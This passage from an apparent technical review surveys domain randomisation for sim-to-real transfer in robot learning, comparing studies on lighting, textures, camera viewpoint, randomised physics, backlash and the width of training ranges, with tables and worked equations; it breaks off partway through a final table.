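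Lighting also matters for opening doors. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid in three stages. First, a policy with access to the exact position of the door and handle learned by reinforcement learning. A second policy, which saw only camera images and the robot's own joint readings, then learned to copy the first. Finally, the second policy improved through further reinforcement learning, so this study is closer to Dai and colleagues' work than most recent studies are.

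The researchers tested six training set-ups on unfamiliar simulated doors. To vary the lighting, they surrounded the scene with one of 5,233 images of different places and times of day, which also changed the backdrop. The table shows average success over three kinds of door. They did not test the two combinations marked with a dash.

| Surfaces in training | Fixed lighting | Random lighting |
|---|---|---|
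| Plain grey | 11.9% | – |
| Random solid colours | – | 67.8% |
| A tenth of the realistic materials | 61.9% | 78.1% |
| All the realistic materials | 68.6% | 83.9% |

Random lighting added about 15 points whether the doors had a few materials or many. Using realistic materials instead of solid colours added a similar amount. A tenth of the materials provided most of the benefit, and the rest added only 6 or 7 points.

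The benefit of random lighting again depended on the task. With all the materials in use, it added 25 points for doors that the robot had to pull open, the longest and hardest task, but only 8 for doors with a push bar. Xue and colleagues varied the camera's position and settings slightly but did not test the effect, so their results don't show whether lighting matters more than the camera for opening doors.

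### Earlier comparisons

In the earlier *Robust visual sim-to-real transfer for robotic manipulation* (2023), Garcia, Strudel and colleagues added one group of randomisation parameters after another. They trained two-camera policies by imitation on seven tasks, including stacking cubes, sweeping up small blocks and straightening a rope, and ran each policy 20 times per task on a real arm.

| Varied in training | Average successes out of 20 |
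|---|---|
| Simple image changes only, such as contrast and small shifts | 0 |
| + textures | 11.3 |
| + lighting and object colours | 14.0 |
| + camera | 17.9 |

The paper gives the last average as 18.6, but its results for the seven tasks average 17.9. Textures gave the largest gain, but they were added first, and parameters added later could fix only the failures that remained. Camera variation was added last and still helped considerably, raising successes from 11 to 19 out of 20 for sweeping and from 11 to 18 for the rope. It made no difference for pushing a cube, which succeeded 18 times with and without it.

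Garcia and colleagues included the camera because calibration is often imprecise, but found that too much variation made the results worse. They measured the effects of lighting and object colour separately on a simpler problem, locating three cubes in real photographs. Adding textures cut the average error from 7.6 to 2.5 cm. Lighting then made no real difference, object colours reduced the error to 1.6 cm, and camera variation reduced it to 1.3 cm.

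Distractors helped least in Jin and colleagues' ranking. But in Alghonaim and Johns' study of estimating an object's position from a photograph, training images with only distractors gave lower position errors than those with only random textures. Using both gave the lowest errors. Networks trained with backgrounds from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, did about as badly as those trained with solid colours. However, the real test photographs all came from varied and cluttered scenes.

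### Why the rankings disagree

The disagreements look less puzzling once the tests are side by side.

| Study | Task | What varied in the tests | Camera range in training | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Handling objects on a real table | Surfaces, lights, clutter, objects | 1 cm | Table height, then camera |
| Wang and colleagues | Walking in simulation | Lighting and camera | 2 cm, 3° | Lighting |
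| Xue and colleagues | Opening simulated doors | Materials and lighting | Slight | Materials and lighting |
| Garcia and colleagues | Handling objects on a real table | Nothing beyond the move to reality | 10 cm, 3° | Textures, then camera |
| Alghonaim and Johns | Locating an object in real photographs | Backgrounds, clutter, light | Up to 70 cm in every version | Distractors |

Randomising a parameter can only help if the tests contain the problem it addresses. Randomising distractors mattered most where every test photograph was cluttered, and little where most trials had a clear table. Varying the lighting mattered most where the light changed in every trial. Moving from a simulator to a real robot introduces unplanned differences, such as a slightly misplaced camera, that tests in the same simulator leave out. This may be one reason randomising spatial parameters worked well on real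 tables.

The size of the change also matters. Jin and colleagues compared 11,000 textures with a camera range of 1 cm, and there is no common scale for measuring how wide those two ranges are. Their ranking therefore applies only to the ranges they tested. A camera range of 10 cm might have helped more or less than 1 cm did.

Finally, the task determines which errors cause an agent to fail. A robot pressing a bell must estimate the table's height to within about a centimetre, while one walking across a room can misjudge distances by much more but must still recognise its target when the lighting changes.

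A sensible test for a new robot is to try the policy in the real setting with nothing else changed. If it fails there, the cause is more likely to be small errors in the camera, the table or the rendering than a lack of unusual textures.

### Better images as well as more varied ones

Several of these studies suggest that realistic images still matter when training is varied. When Jin and colleagues varied all five parameters but used their lowest-quality rendering, average success on the real robot fell from 37.8% to 15.2%, about the same as when they randomised only backgrounds. Medium-quality rendering gave 30.2%. Badly wrong physics did less harm than poor rendering. With almost no friction and gravity about 200 times too weak, the policies still succeeded 30.1% of the time.

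Alghonaim and Johns tested rendering separately, with known colours and no distractors. Without directional lights in the simulator, their networks misjudged the object's position across the image by 4.4 cm. Adding these lights cut the error to 1.4 cm, and better shadows, smoother edges and a little added noise cut it to 0.5 cm. A high-quality image took about three times as long to render as the simplest kind. When they fixed the total rendering time, replacing a quarter of the simplest images with high-quality ones gave a large improvement, but replacing more brought no consistent gain.

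Realism and variety are hard to separate in some comparisons. Garcia and colleagues found that detailed textures based on real materials worked much better than random checks and gradients, but the detailed textures were also more varied, as were the realistic materials in the door study.

### Does randomising the camera solve the camera problem?

A range of 1 or 2 cm can cover a calibration error, but it is much smaller than the 20 cm move that made Dai and colleagues' agents fail. Garcia and colleagues used a wider range, 10 cm in each direction, but even that gave only partial protection. Their policy stacked cubes in all 20 trials in the usual scene and in at least 16 of 20 under new lighting, object colours or a patterned tablecloth. With the cameras moved, it succeeded in 11 of 20, compared with 8 for a policy trained on real demonstrations from fixed cameras. Garcia and colleagues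 do not report how far they moved the cameras in this test, so the new positions may have been outside the training range.

Nakura, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies*, removed that ambiguity by drawing the training and test cameras from the same wide range. Two external cameras were aimed over the robot's shoulders from 0.8 to 1.2 metres away, across a 50-degree arc on each side, and a third was mounted on its wrist. All the policies learned by imitation, and the main task was opening a simulated cabinet, for which there were 989 demonstrations.

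The cabinet scores below measure how far the policy opened the door, as a percentage of what the expert achieved. The scores for the other two tasks, placing a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg, are success rates.

| Policy | Cabinet, fixed cameras | Cabinet, random cameras | Can, random cameras | Nut, random cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy (a common method) | 56.1 | 33.2 | 1.3% | 2.7% |
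| ACT (another common method) | 58.9 | 39.2 | 35.3% | 20.0% |
| Positions within the image | 59.1 | 39.5 | 68.7% | 24.0% |
| Same, with each pixel's line of sight | 63.6 | 39.5 | 68.0% | 22.7% |
| Scene redrawn from standard viewpoints | 59.1 | 52.8 | 62.0% | 32.0% |
| Positions relative to the robot | 69.1 | 64.4 | 96.7% | 29.3% |

The two common methods scored between a third and two-fifths lower on the cabinet task when the cameras varied, even though training had covered the whole test range. So varying the camera in training pushes a policy to handle other viewpoints, but many networks learn this poorly from about a thousand demonstrations. More demonstrations might narrow the gap.

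The policy in the last row, which Nakura and colleagues call VGP, gets much of this skill from its design. It divides each image into patches and uses depth measurements to calculate where each patch lies relative to the robot's base:

$$p = C\left(d\,K^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}u\\ v\\ 1\end{pmatrix}\right) + t$$

u and v give the patch's place in the image, and d is its depth. The matrix K describes the lens, and C and t are the camera's orientation and position. If the camera moves, u, v, d, C and t change, but p stays the same for the same point on the cabinet.

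The network then compares patches with the gripper through a mechanism called rotary encoding. It turns a pair of numbers q that describes the gripper, and a pair k that describes a patch, by angles proportional to their positions. For one coordinate x,

$$\left(\mathrm{Rot}(\omega x_{\text{gripper}})\,q\right)^{\top}\left(\mathrm{Rot}(\omega x_{\text{patch}})\,k\right) = q^{\top}\,\mathrm{Rot}\!\left(\omega\,(x_{\text{patch}} - x_{\text{gripper}})\right)k$$

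where Rot is a rotation in the plane and ω sets how quickly the angle grows with distance. Only the difference in position is left. This is the same cancellation that would let a policy steer by the distance between ball and gripper, except that the designers have built it into the network and training no longer has to discover it.

The other important choice was to keep all the patches. Versions that compressed each image into a short summary averaged 37% to 40% on the three tasks with random cameras, compared with 63.5% for the full design. The choice of image encoder mattered less, with averages from 57% to 63.5%. For the nut, however, redrawing the scene from standard viewpoints worked slightly better than using robot-based positions.

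The method needs depth measurements and a calibrated camera in training and in use. It tolerated realistic calibration errors but performed worse as the depth readings became noisier. When the cameras moved beyond the training range, its cabinet score fell from 64.4 to 51.4. After training on simulated microwaves, it also beat the line-of-sight and standard-viewpoint methods on a real robot, in 30 trials per method with three pairs of camera positions.

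### Making new viewpoints from real recordings

In *InfiNoVA*, Gottam, Rueckert and Dave (2026) varied the viewpoint without a simulator. They used five cameras around a small robot arm to record 70 demonstrations of each of four tasks. They then rebuilt every moment as a 3D scene and rendered it from many new positions, from one side of the workspace to the other and from table level to directly overhead. The robot's actions stayed the same, so each demonstration could supply up to 100 new training episodes.

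A policy trained on the original view succeeded 65.3% of the time with the camera in its usual place and 7.5% of the time from random viewpoints. Adding the new views to training raised success from random viewpoints to 40.5%, recovering a little over half of the drop.

Adding physical cameras helped less than rendering new views. In a cube pick-and-place task tested from random viewpoints, the policy trained on one view scored 6%, a policy trained on all five real cameras scored 24%, and one trained on rendered views scored 40%. The five camera positions may have been too sparse for the policy to learn what to do between them. But each policy trained for the same number of passes through its data, and the rendered dataset was much larger, so part of the advantage of rendered views may come from longer training.

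Images from new viewpoints also have to show the same objects as the original scene. Gottam and colleagues tried VISTA, which generates a new view from a single image, but average success from random viewpoints stayed at 7.5%. Its images sometimes lost a cube or a bowl, or showed a second cube while the robot was holding the only one. The recorded action no longer matched the image, so the policy was learning from contradictory examples. A simulator avoids this problem because it renders every view from the stored positions of the objects.

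### Using an encoder that already understands geometry

Another approach is to change the network that processes the images and keep the robot's training cameras as they are. *GeoAware-VLA* (Abouzeid, Mansour and colleagues, 2025) replaced the usual image encoder with VGGT, a network already trained to infer depth, 3D shape and camera position from ordinary pictures. Only the rest of the policy was trained, again by imitation. On the LIBERO tasks, success from three unfamiliar viewpoints averaged 82.6%, compared with 37.9% for the same policy with its original encoder. From the training viewpoint the two were almost equal, at 95.2% and 94.2%.

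The improvement was uneven. On LIBERO's longest tasks, the new encoder raised success from unfamiliar viewpoints from 3.7% to 47.3%, still about half its score from the usual viewpoint. VGGT had also learned from a huge range of viewpoints before it was used on the robot, so this approach moves the variation to an earlier stage of training rather than removing it. Nakura and colleagues are more doubtful about relying on such an encoder alone, citing another VGGT-based policy that got sharply worse when the camera turned only modestly.

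## Which physical changes does randomised physics help with?

Randomised physics helps most with properties that strongly affect the task and whose test values fall inside the training range. An excavator that had to dig up obstacles succeeded far more often after training with varied soil and obstacles. But a four-legged robot walked well without any dynamics randomisation, and adding it helped only with longer control delays. Effects that the simulator leaves out, such as slack in gears, are harder to deal with because they have no parameter to randomise.

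A policy can ignore changes in appearance such as the colour of a table, but a change in physics can require a different action. A heavy object needs a harder push than a light one, though the two may look the same. When training varies a hidden property like mass, the policy can either learn an action that works tolerably well across the range or infer the property's value from the results of its recent actions.

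### Pushing a box of unknown mass

Suppose a policy has to push a box so that it accelerates at 1 (the units don't matter). The box has a mass of 1 or 2 with equal probability, and both versions look identical. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so the right force is 1 for the light box and 2 for the heavy one. A policy that uses the same force F for both has a mean squared error of

$$E(F) = \frac{1}{2}\left[(F-1)^2 + \left(\frac{F}{2}-1\right)^2\right]$$

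This is smallest at F = 1.2, where the light box accelerates at 1.2 and the heavy one at 0.6. The policy gets both accelerations wrong, and longer training won't help because no other single force does better.

A policy with memory can push the box once with a force of 1 and observe whether the box accelerates at 1 or 0.5. This gives it enough information to use the right force from the second push onwards.

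A box of mass 4 is outside the training range. The single force of 1.2 accelerates it at only 0.3. With memory, the result depends on what the policy learned to do after the test push:

| Policy | Mass 1 | Mass 2 | Mass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses a force of 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Tests, then picks a force of 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tests, then calculates the force | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As with reliance on a fixed camera, the two policies with memory earn the same reward in training, so the reward doesn't determine which one the network learns. Training on every mass between 1 and 2 would favour calculating the force over choosing between two values, but it still wouldn't determine what the network does at a mass of 4. If the motor can't exert a force greater than 2, no policy will succeed at that mass.

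A policy can also succeed without identifying the mass, by correcting the force after each push:

$$F_{t+1} = F_t + (1 - a_t)$$

where a_t is the acceleration that the force F_t produced. Each correction multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 1/m, where m is the mass. The error disappears after one correction at mass 1, halves each time at mass 2 and shrinks by a quarter each time at mass 4. This policy therefore works well above the training range, but not far below it. At a mass of 0.4, each correction overshoots so much that the error grows by half.

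### Does memory help in practice?

*Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (Xie, Da and colleagues, 2020) traces dynamics randomisation to an earlier experiment in which a robot arm learned to push an object to a target. The policies trained entirely in simulation with varied physics and learned to adapt to the physics they encountered. They performed about as well on the real arm as in simulation, even with significant calibration errors.

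Memory was less successful when Packer and colleagues tested RL², which gives a recurrent network its last action and reward as well as the current state. The physics stays the same for several episodes, so the network can use the early ones to estimate, for example, how heavy a pole is. But RL² was difficult to train, and it never performed as well as the ordinary algorithms given the same training resources. This shows that learning to use memory can be hard, but a policy that had learned to do so might still benefit from it.

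*Crossing The Gap* (2020) compared several ways of transferring policies to new physics without further training. Across three tasks, the methods that infer the physics while the robot is operating performed worse than the others. A policy with memory won't necessarily use it to infer the physics. Dai and colleagues' agents relied on their memory layer even though the physics never changed.

Some methods fall between a policy that compromises across different physics and one that fully infers the physics it faces. *Learning Agile Robotic Locomotion Skills by Imitating Animals* (2020) trained policies for the Laikago, a four-legged robot, using a compact code that describes the simulator's physics. A few trials on the real robot were then enough to adapt the policy. Limiting how much information the code can carry makes the policy more robust but less adaptable.

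### Tests in simulation

Packer and colleagues found that standard algorithms cope better with new values inside the training range than outside it. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar test on five simulated tasks. They varied masses in all five tasks, and friction and gravity in the three walking and hopping tasks. Two of those three tasks also had wind. They used PPO, as Dai and colleagues did, to train policies that had no memory.

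The physical values came from bell curves around the defaults, so extreme values were rare in training but not excluded. These scores combine the returns from tests with small and large departures from the default physics, averaged over 12 training runs:

| Task | Fixed physics | Randomised physics | Fixed physics, smaller network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing one pole | 942 | 999 | 999 |
| Balancing two poles | 7,014 | 8,174 | 8,032 |
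| Hopper | 1,640 | 1,940 | 1,970 |
| Two-legged walker | 2,114 | 2,233 | 2,316 |
| Half-cheetah (a flat, running figure) | 1,871 | 3,748 | 3,035 |

Randomising the physics gave a statistically significant improvement on every task except the walker. But training a smaller network on fixed physics, with 16 units per layer instead of 64, worked about as well on four of the tasks and achieved much of the gain on the fifth. So randomisation may help partly by stopping a large network from overfitting to one simulator. Zhao and colleagues did not combine the two changes, so it's unclear how much randomisation would help a small network.

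For the walker, they also reported separate results for each spread of physical values:

| Spread of values in the test | Fixed physics | Randomised physics (spread 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (default physics) | 3,725 | 3,418 |
| 0.2 | 3,229 | 2,985 |
| 0.4 | 2,462 | 2,468 |

Randomisation didn't help the walker even when the test used the same spread as training. The randomised policies also received less reward during training (2,445 against 3,129), and every run stopped after 4 million timesteps, so they may have needed longer to learn.

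Randomised physics also helped with changes absent from training. It raised scores under noisy sensor readings by 15% to 58% across the five tasks and improved results under noisy actions on four of them. A policy that has learned to recover from unexpected movements may recover in the same way whether an unfamiliar mass or a bad sensor reading caused them.

In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) tested a much narrower range. Their task was to balance a pendulum on a flying quadrotor in Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator. They trained one policy with fixed physics and another with the mass, inertia and motor response times varying independently by up to 10% in either direction. They drew new values every 10 episodes.

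In 1,000 test episodes drawn from the same range, the fixed-physics policy scored 440 on average (standard deviation 176) and the randomised one 643 (standard deviation 232). With so many episodes, the gap is unlikely to come from an unlucky draw of test conditions, but it could partly reflect differences between training runs. In a separate hovering task, the final return varied by about 7% between runs that differed only in their random seed. The pendulum result is good evidence of a benefit inside the range, but it doesn't show whether randomisation helps with a quadrotor that is 30% too heavy. Haridevan and colleagues also flew a real quadrotor, but with a path-following policy.

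### Soil, obstacles and an excavator

Kadokawa, Alcantara Tacora and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of physical and visual randomisation in *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026). They used reinforcement learning to train a policy to remove obstacles from the ground with a 12-ton excavator. Before each scoop, the policy receives a map of the terrain's height and another showing the obstacle, then chooses where to dig, how deep to go and how far to drag the bucket.

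The researchers removed one group of randomised parameters at a time and tested the resulting policies on seven obstacle shapes in the fully randomised simulator:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Soil, obstacles and camera randomised | 91.2% |
| Without camera randomisation | 76.5% |
| Without obstacle randomisation | 69.2% |
| Without soil randomisation | 61.4% |
| Without any of the three | 32.5% |

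Kadokawa and colleagues found that varying the soil and obstacles mattered more than varying the camera, even though the camera could shift by 10 cm and rotate by 10 degrees, and its height measurements could be off by up to 30 cm. They conclude that physical randomisation is essential and camera randomisation is complementary.

However, the physical groups varied more than mass and friction. The obstacle group also varied shape by joining up to eight blocks together, whereas policies without this variation were trained with only a single block. The soil group added heaps of earth, which were absent from the default setting. Heaps and shapes are visible in the maps, so the policy doesn't have to infer them as it would a hidden mass. The experiment therefore shows that varied digging conditions matter, but not how much of the benefit came from varying hidden physical properties.

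*Learning Purely Tactile In-Hand Manipulation with a Torque-Controlled Hand* (2022) trained a robot hand to manipulate a cube by touch alone. Randomising the geometry was more important than randomising the dynamics.

The excavator policy has no memory of earlier scoops and chooses each one from the current maps. But it gets new maps after every scoop, so it can respond if the obstacle has moved less than expected. This is similar to the policy that corrects its force after every push.

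On the real excavator, the fully randomised policy succeeded more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 20% for the policy trained without any of the three groups. The results were similar in a second simulator that simulated soil more accurately. These tests removed all three groups together, so they can't show which group mattered most for transfer to reality.

Kadokawa and colleagues also gave the real and simulated excavators the same digging commands. When they varied the mass of the simulated soil, the range of simulated bucket paths included the real ones. This suggests that the real soil was within the training range, at least in how strongly it resisted the bucket.

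### A robot that walked without randomised physics

Xie and colleagues trained a Laikago to trot and pace in simulation without dynamics randomisation, and both gaits worked on the real robot. The robot could trot carrying an extra 10 kg and pace carrying an extra 8 kg. In simulation, the policies tolerated larger modelling errors than researchers usually include in training. The manufacturer's figure for the body's mass is typically within 5% of the true value.

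Feedback probably explains much of this. The policy receives the robot's estimated speed and joint positions many times a second, so it can respond to the effects of a heavy load without identifying the load. When Xie and colleagues removed the estimate of body speed, the pacing robot often fell sideways. Adding random sideways pushes to training didn't fix the problem.

The stiffness of the joints also mattered. A controller turns the policy's target angle into a motor torque:

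$$\tau = k_p\,(j_{\text{target}} - j) - k_d\,\dot{j}$$

Here j is the joint's angle and j̇ its speed. The gain k_p acts like the stiffness of a spring, and k_d slows the movement. With a k_p of 40, the leg gives way if a foot lands at an unexpected moment. Raising k_p to 160 makes the leg follow its planned path much more closely, so small timing errors matter more, and the trotting policy failed on the real robot at this setting.

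The next table gives the largest disturbances that the policies tolerated in simulation, averaged over three policies of each type. The randomised policies trained with varied mass, inertia, motor gain and control delay (0 to 20 milliseconds).

| Policy | Extra mass | Delay | Sideways push | Worked on the real robot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing, standard design | 20 kg | 17 ms | 43 N | Yes |
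| Pacing, no body speed | 18 kg | 12 ms | 22 N | No |
| Same, randomised | 9 kg | 38 ms | 13 N | No |
| Trotting, standard design | 9 kg | 17 ms | 50 N | Yes |
| Trotting, stiff joints | 18 kg | 17 ms | 18 N | No |
| Same, randomised | 8 kg | 41 ms | 12 N | No |

Randomisation greatly increased the delay these policies could handle, even beyond the training range. But it lowered their average tolerance of extra mass, even though mass was one of the randomised parameters. The real robot's delay is usually less than 4 ms, so the extra tolerance of delay was of little use.

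This is limited evidence against randomisation, because the table has no randomised version of the standard design. For that design, Xie and colleagues report that randomisation cut the trotting robot's top speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second. They also trained a policy with only the delay randomised, up to 20 ms. It tolerated delays of 32 ms both in simulation and on the real robot, compared with about 17 ms without randomisation.

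A delay may be especially harmful because it disrupts the feedback a policy uses to cope with other errors. In the box example, the correction rule finds the right force for a mass of 1 in a single step. If each acceleration reading arrives one step late, the same rule keeps correcting errors that no longer exist, and the acceleration swings around the target indefinitely. Smaller corrections would let the acceleration settle, but training without delays does not encourage them.

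Xie and colleagues recommend testing which parameters cause failures and randomising only those, which will differ between robots. They note that the Ghost Minitaur, another four-legged robot, needed randomised delays because its control loop was slow. They did not test slippery ground, which had caused them few problems in practice.

Some tasks depend even less on accurate physics. Robot arms that Jin and colleagues trained by imitation kept most of their success rate even when the physics used in training was badly wrong.

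### When the same randomisation helped and hurt

In *Analysis of Randomization Effects on Sim2Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Josifovski, Malmir and colleagues (2022) tested randomisation on two joints of a real KUKA robot arm, which had to reach a target and stay there. They randomised the delay in the arm's observations, the response of its motors, and the noise in its readings and actions.

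The score is the negative sum of the arm's distance from the target at each timestep, so values closer to zero are better. In the first experiment, the joints could turn at up to 57 degrees per second in training but only 20 in the tests. In the second, the limit was 20 degrees per second in both training and the tests.

| Training | Real arm, faster training | Real arm, matching speeds |
|---|---|---|
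| No randomisation | −142.5 | −129.1 |
| All parameters randomised from the start | −109.1 | −197.2 |
| No randomisation, then each parameter on its own in turn | −113.0 to −132.7 | −115.2 to −135.2 |

Full randomisation gave the best result in the first experiment and the worst in the second. The researchers suggest that slower joints made the task harder to explore, and the same amount of randomisation then prevented the policy from learning well. The simulation results support this, as the best randomised policy scored only −158.7 in the default simulator, compared with −79.1 for the best policy without randomisation.

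The speed mismatch may also explain why randomisation helped in the first experiment. Varying the motors' response could have prepared the policy for slower joints, even though the speed limit was not randomised. The arm reached a joint limit in 46% of episodes without randomisation, compared with 8% after full randomisation. When the speeds matched, the rates were 10% without randomisation and 16% after full randomisation. Reaching a limit ends the episode with a large penalty, so these failures probably account for part of the difference in scores.

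Randomising one parameter at a time, and stopping before moving on to the next, was more consistent, with similar scores in both experiments. Continuing to randomise earlier parameters while adding new ones worked less well. The researchers tried this only in the first experiment, where scores on the real arm ranged from −118.9 to −171.8. The order of the parameters mattered with both methods. Each result on the real arm comes from one policy, and Josifovski and colleagues say they would need more trials to establish whether the differences are statistically significant.

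### Effects missing from the simulator

Backlash is slack in a robot's gears or tendons. When a motor reverses direction, it has to take up this slack before the joint moves. If a simulator connects its motors directly to the joints, no choice of mass or friction will reproduce the effect. Similarly, a simulator with rigid contacts cannot reproduce soft rubber fingertips, because it has no parameter for how far they deform.

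One solution is to add the missing effect and randomise its strength. *Predicting Sim-to-Real Transfer with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2020) separates such custom physics from ordinary parameter randomisation. Its additions include backlash, wind, delayed actions and a cube that sometimes freezes, to imitate one stuck in a robot's hand.

*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) uses a simple rule for backlash in a simulated hand:

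$$\tau_b = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |q_{\text{target}} - q| < \epsilon \\ \tau_c & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here q is the joint's angle and τ_c is the torque the motor would normally apply. If the joint is within ε of its target, it receives no torque. Training draws ε at random to represent different amounts of wear, so the simulation now includes the missing effect as a randomised parameter.

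The rule is still only an approximation, because real slack depends on which way the joint last moved and the rule uses only the current distance from the target. The backlash model in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) also tracks how much slack each joint has at a given moment, with separate limits for the two directions. Randomising the amount of slack helps when its size is uncertain, but may not help if the model describes the wrong kind of slack.

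Simulators can add timing errors in a similar way. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) multiplies two random factors to set the delay before an action takes effect. One factor changes once per episode and the other at every step. A policy with memory could infer the per-episode factor but would have to tolerate the per-step one.

Cruder methods don't require a model of the cause. *Learning Purely Tactile In-Hand Manipulation* used "sticky" actions, which repeated the previous action 10% of the time, to compensate for possible timing errors. *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026) randomly left some joints following old commands, so the fingers moved out of step. This closely matches the main problems the researchers saw on their real robot hands, which were motor lag, backlash and missed commands. The method can imitate several causes at once because each makes a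 joint respond late or not at all.

Random forces can represent modelling errors that act like unexpected pushes. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, the simulator sometimes pushed the object in a random direction to account for physics it did not model. Each episode used a new randomly drawn probability of a push at each timestep, between 0.1% and 10%. Policies trained this way have to recover when the object doesn't move as expected.

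Random forces prepare a policy less well for errors that always act in the same direction. Suppose the simulator assumes that a box has a mass of 1, but its real mass is 2. A push of force F then accelerates the box at F/2 instead of F, as if an extra force of F/2 opposed every push. A random force is as likely to help the push as to oppose it, so it doesn't teach the policy to push harder. Backlash also depends on the robot's own actions, and random forces don't reproduce that dependence.

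In practice, random forces may still be enough. *Crossing The Gap* found that domain randomisation did no better than random forces across its three tasks, with little tuning for each task. This may be because both methods mainly teach policies to recover from mistakes. Random forces are also much easier to set up, because nobody has to choose a range for every mass and friction value. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, though, random pushes couldn't make up for the missing estimate of body speed.

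Fitting the simulator to measurements of the robot first can leave less for randomisation to cover. *PyRUA-Dex* (2026) did this for a pair of robot hands, although its policies are programs written by coding agents, not trained by reinforcement learning. During a fast five-finger grasp, the joint angles in the manufacturer's model differed from those of the real hands by about 3 degrees. After the researchers fitted the model to measurements of the hands, the difference was less than 0.2 degrees on motions not used for fitting. They then randomised what remained uncertain, including friction, motor gains and object masses. The comparison covers only joint angles, so it doesn't show whether the simulated fingertips press on an object as the real ones do.

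## How wide should the ranges be, and what does width cost?

Training ranges need to cover the conditions a policy is likely to face, but making them much wider often doesn't help and can make the policy worse. In a 2026 comparison on 18 simulated tasks, the widest ranges did not consistently beat narrower ones, even in tests under conditions that only the widest ranges covered. Several methods now set the width automatically, though somebody still has to list the parameters to randomise.

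### Why a wider range can make a policy worse

Take again a policy that pushes a box of unknown mass, always with the same force, and should make it accelerate at 1. The default mass is 1. If training draws the mass uniformly between a and b, the force with the smallest mean squared error is

$$F = \frac{ab}{b-a}\,\ln\frac{b}{a}$$

| Masses in training | Best force | Acceleration at mass 0.5 | At mass 1 | At mass 1.5 |
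|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.82 | 1.65 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.33 |

Light boxes overshoot badly, so the best force falls as the range widens. The policy trained on the widest range handles a mass of 0.5 almost perfectly but moves the default box at half the intended acceleration. It also does worse at a mass of 1.5 than the policy trained on 0.9 to 1.1, although that narrow range doesn't include 1.5. A policy with memory or feedback could avoid this, but real policies often lose some performance. Xie and colleagues' trotting robot, for example, lost almost a fifth of its top speed when they randomised its physics.

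A wider range also makes learning noisier. Let g be the change to one network weight that training estimates from a single episode, and ξ the randomised parameters in that episode. The variance of g splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(g) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\mathrm{Var}(g \mid \xi)\right] + \mathrm{Var}_{\xi}\left(\mathbb{E}[g \mid \xi]\right)$$

The first part is the ordinary noise within one simulator. The second is the variation between simulators, which is zero when the physics is fixed and usually grows with the range. With boxes of mass 1 and 2, the best single force is 1.2. At that force, an episode with the light box lowers the force and one with the heavy box raises it by the same amount. Averaging over M independent episodes divides both parts by M, so running more episodes can offset the noise.

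Zhao and Hospedales (2021), in *Robust Domain Randomised Reinforcement Learning through Peer-to-Peer Distillation*, measured the effect of width on two simulated tasks, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant". One number, ε, set the width of every range. At ε = 0.5, mass varied by up to 25% in either direction, friction by up to 15% and gravity by up to 12.5%, and the wind and starting position also varied. They trained PPO policies at different widths and tested them all at ε = 0.5.

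Training return fell steadily as the range widened, while test return rose at first and then dropped rapidly once ε in training passed about 0.5. Extra width therefore improved test return until the training range roughly matched the test range, and reduced it after that.

Part of that harm comes from the learning algorithm. Zhao and Hospedales also trained two networks side by side, each in its own randomly drawn simulator, and penalised them whenever they would act differently in the same state. As the ranges widened, the networks' training return fell much as PPO's did, but their test return stayed stable up to much wider ranges. Their gradients also varied less than PPO's on the two tasks where the researchers measured this. Because the researchers compared gradients between methods rather than between widths, the result doesn't show directly how much noise a wider range adds.

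### Eighteen tasks and five widths

*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) reports the most systematic test of width. Its 18 tasks come from a standard set of simulated control problems, such as making a two-legged figure walk, swinging up a pole or spinning a hinged object with a finger. The team trained PPO, SAC (which learns from a store of past experience) and TD-MPC2 (which learns a model of the task and plans with it), each with the default physics and with four widths of randomisation. The ranges below are multiples of the default values.

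| Training range | Body mass | Joint damping | Motor strength | Friction | Link length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.85–1.15 | 0.7–1.5 | 0.85–1.15 | 0.7–1.3 | 0.95–1.05 |
| Moderate | 0.8–1.2 | 0.6–1.7 | 0.8–1.2 | 0.6–1.4 | 0.9–1.1 |
| Broad | 0.7–1.3 | 0.5–2.0 | 0.7–1.3 | 0.5–1.5 | 0.85–1.15 |
| Extensive | 0.5–1.8 | 0.3–3.0 | 0.5–1.6 | 0.3–2.0 | 0.8–1.2 |

The tests used two sets of 15 fixed environments. In the near-default tests, every parameter came from the narrow range. In the shifted tests, every parameter came from the part of the broad range outside the narrow one, so a body might have 0.75 or 1.25 times its default mass.

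In the near-default tests, policies trained on the narrow range often beat those trained with fixed physics, and widening the range further could reduce the gain. The narrow range already covers all of these tests, so extra width only makes training harder without adding useful coverage.

On the shifted tests, the broad and extensive ranges didn't consistently beat the narrow or moderate range, even though they covered all of these tests and the narrow range covered none. All three algorithms did well on the finger-spinning task with narrow randomisation. Randomisation substantially improved SAC at walking and standing, but broader ranges lowered the scores for several other pairs of algorithm and task.

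Hamed and colleagues suggest that a broad range makes the task harder to learn and spreads experience thinly. For their ranges, the next table gives the share of training environments in which all five values fall within a test set's intervals, assuming that training draws each value independently.

| Training range | Covers the near-default tests? | Covers the shifted tests? | Training like the near-default tests | Training like the shifted tests |
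|---|---|---|---|---|
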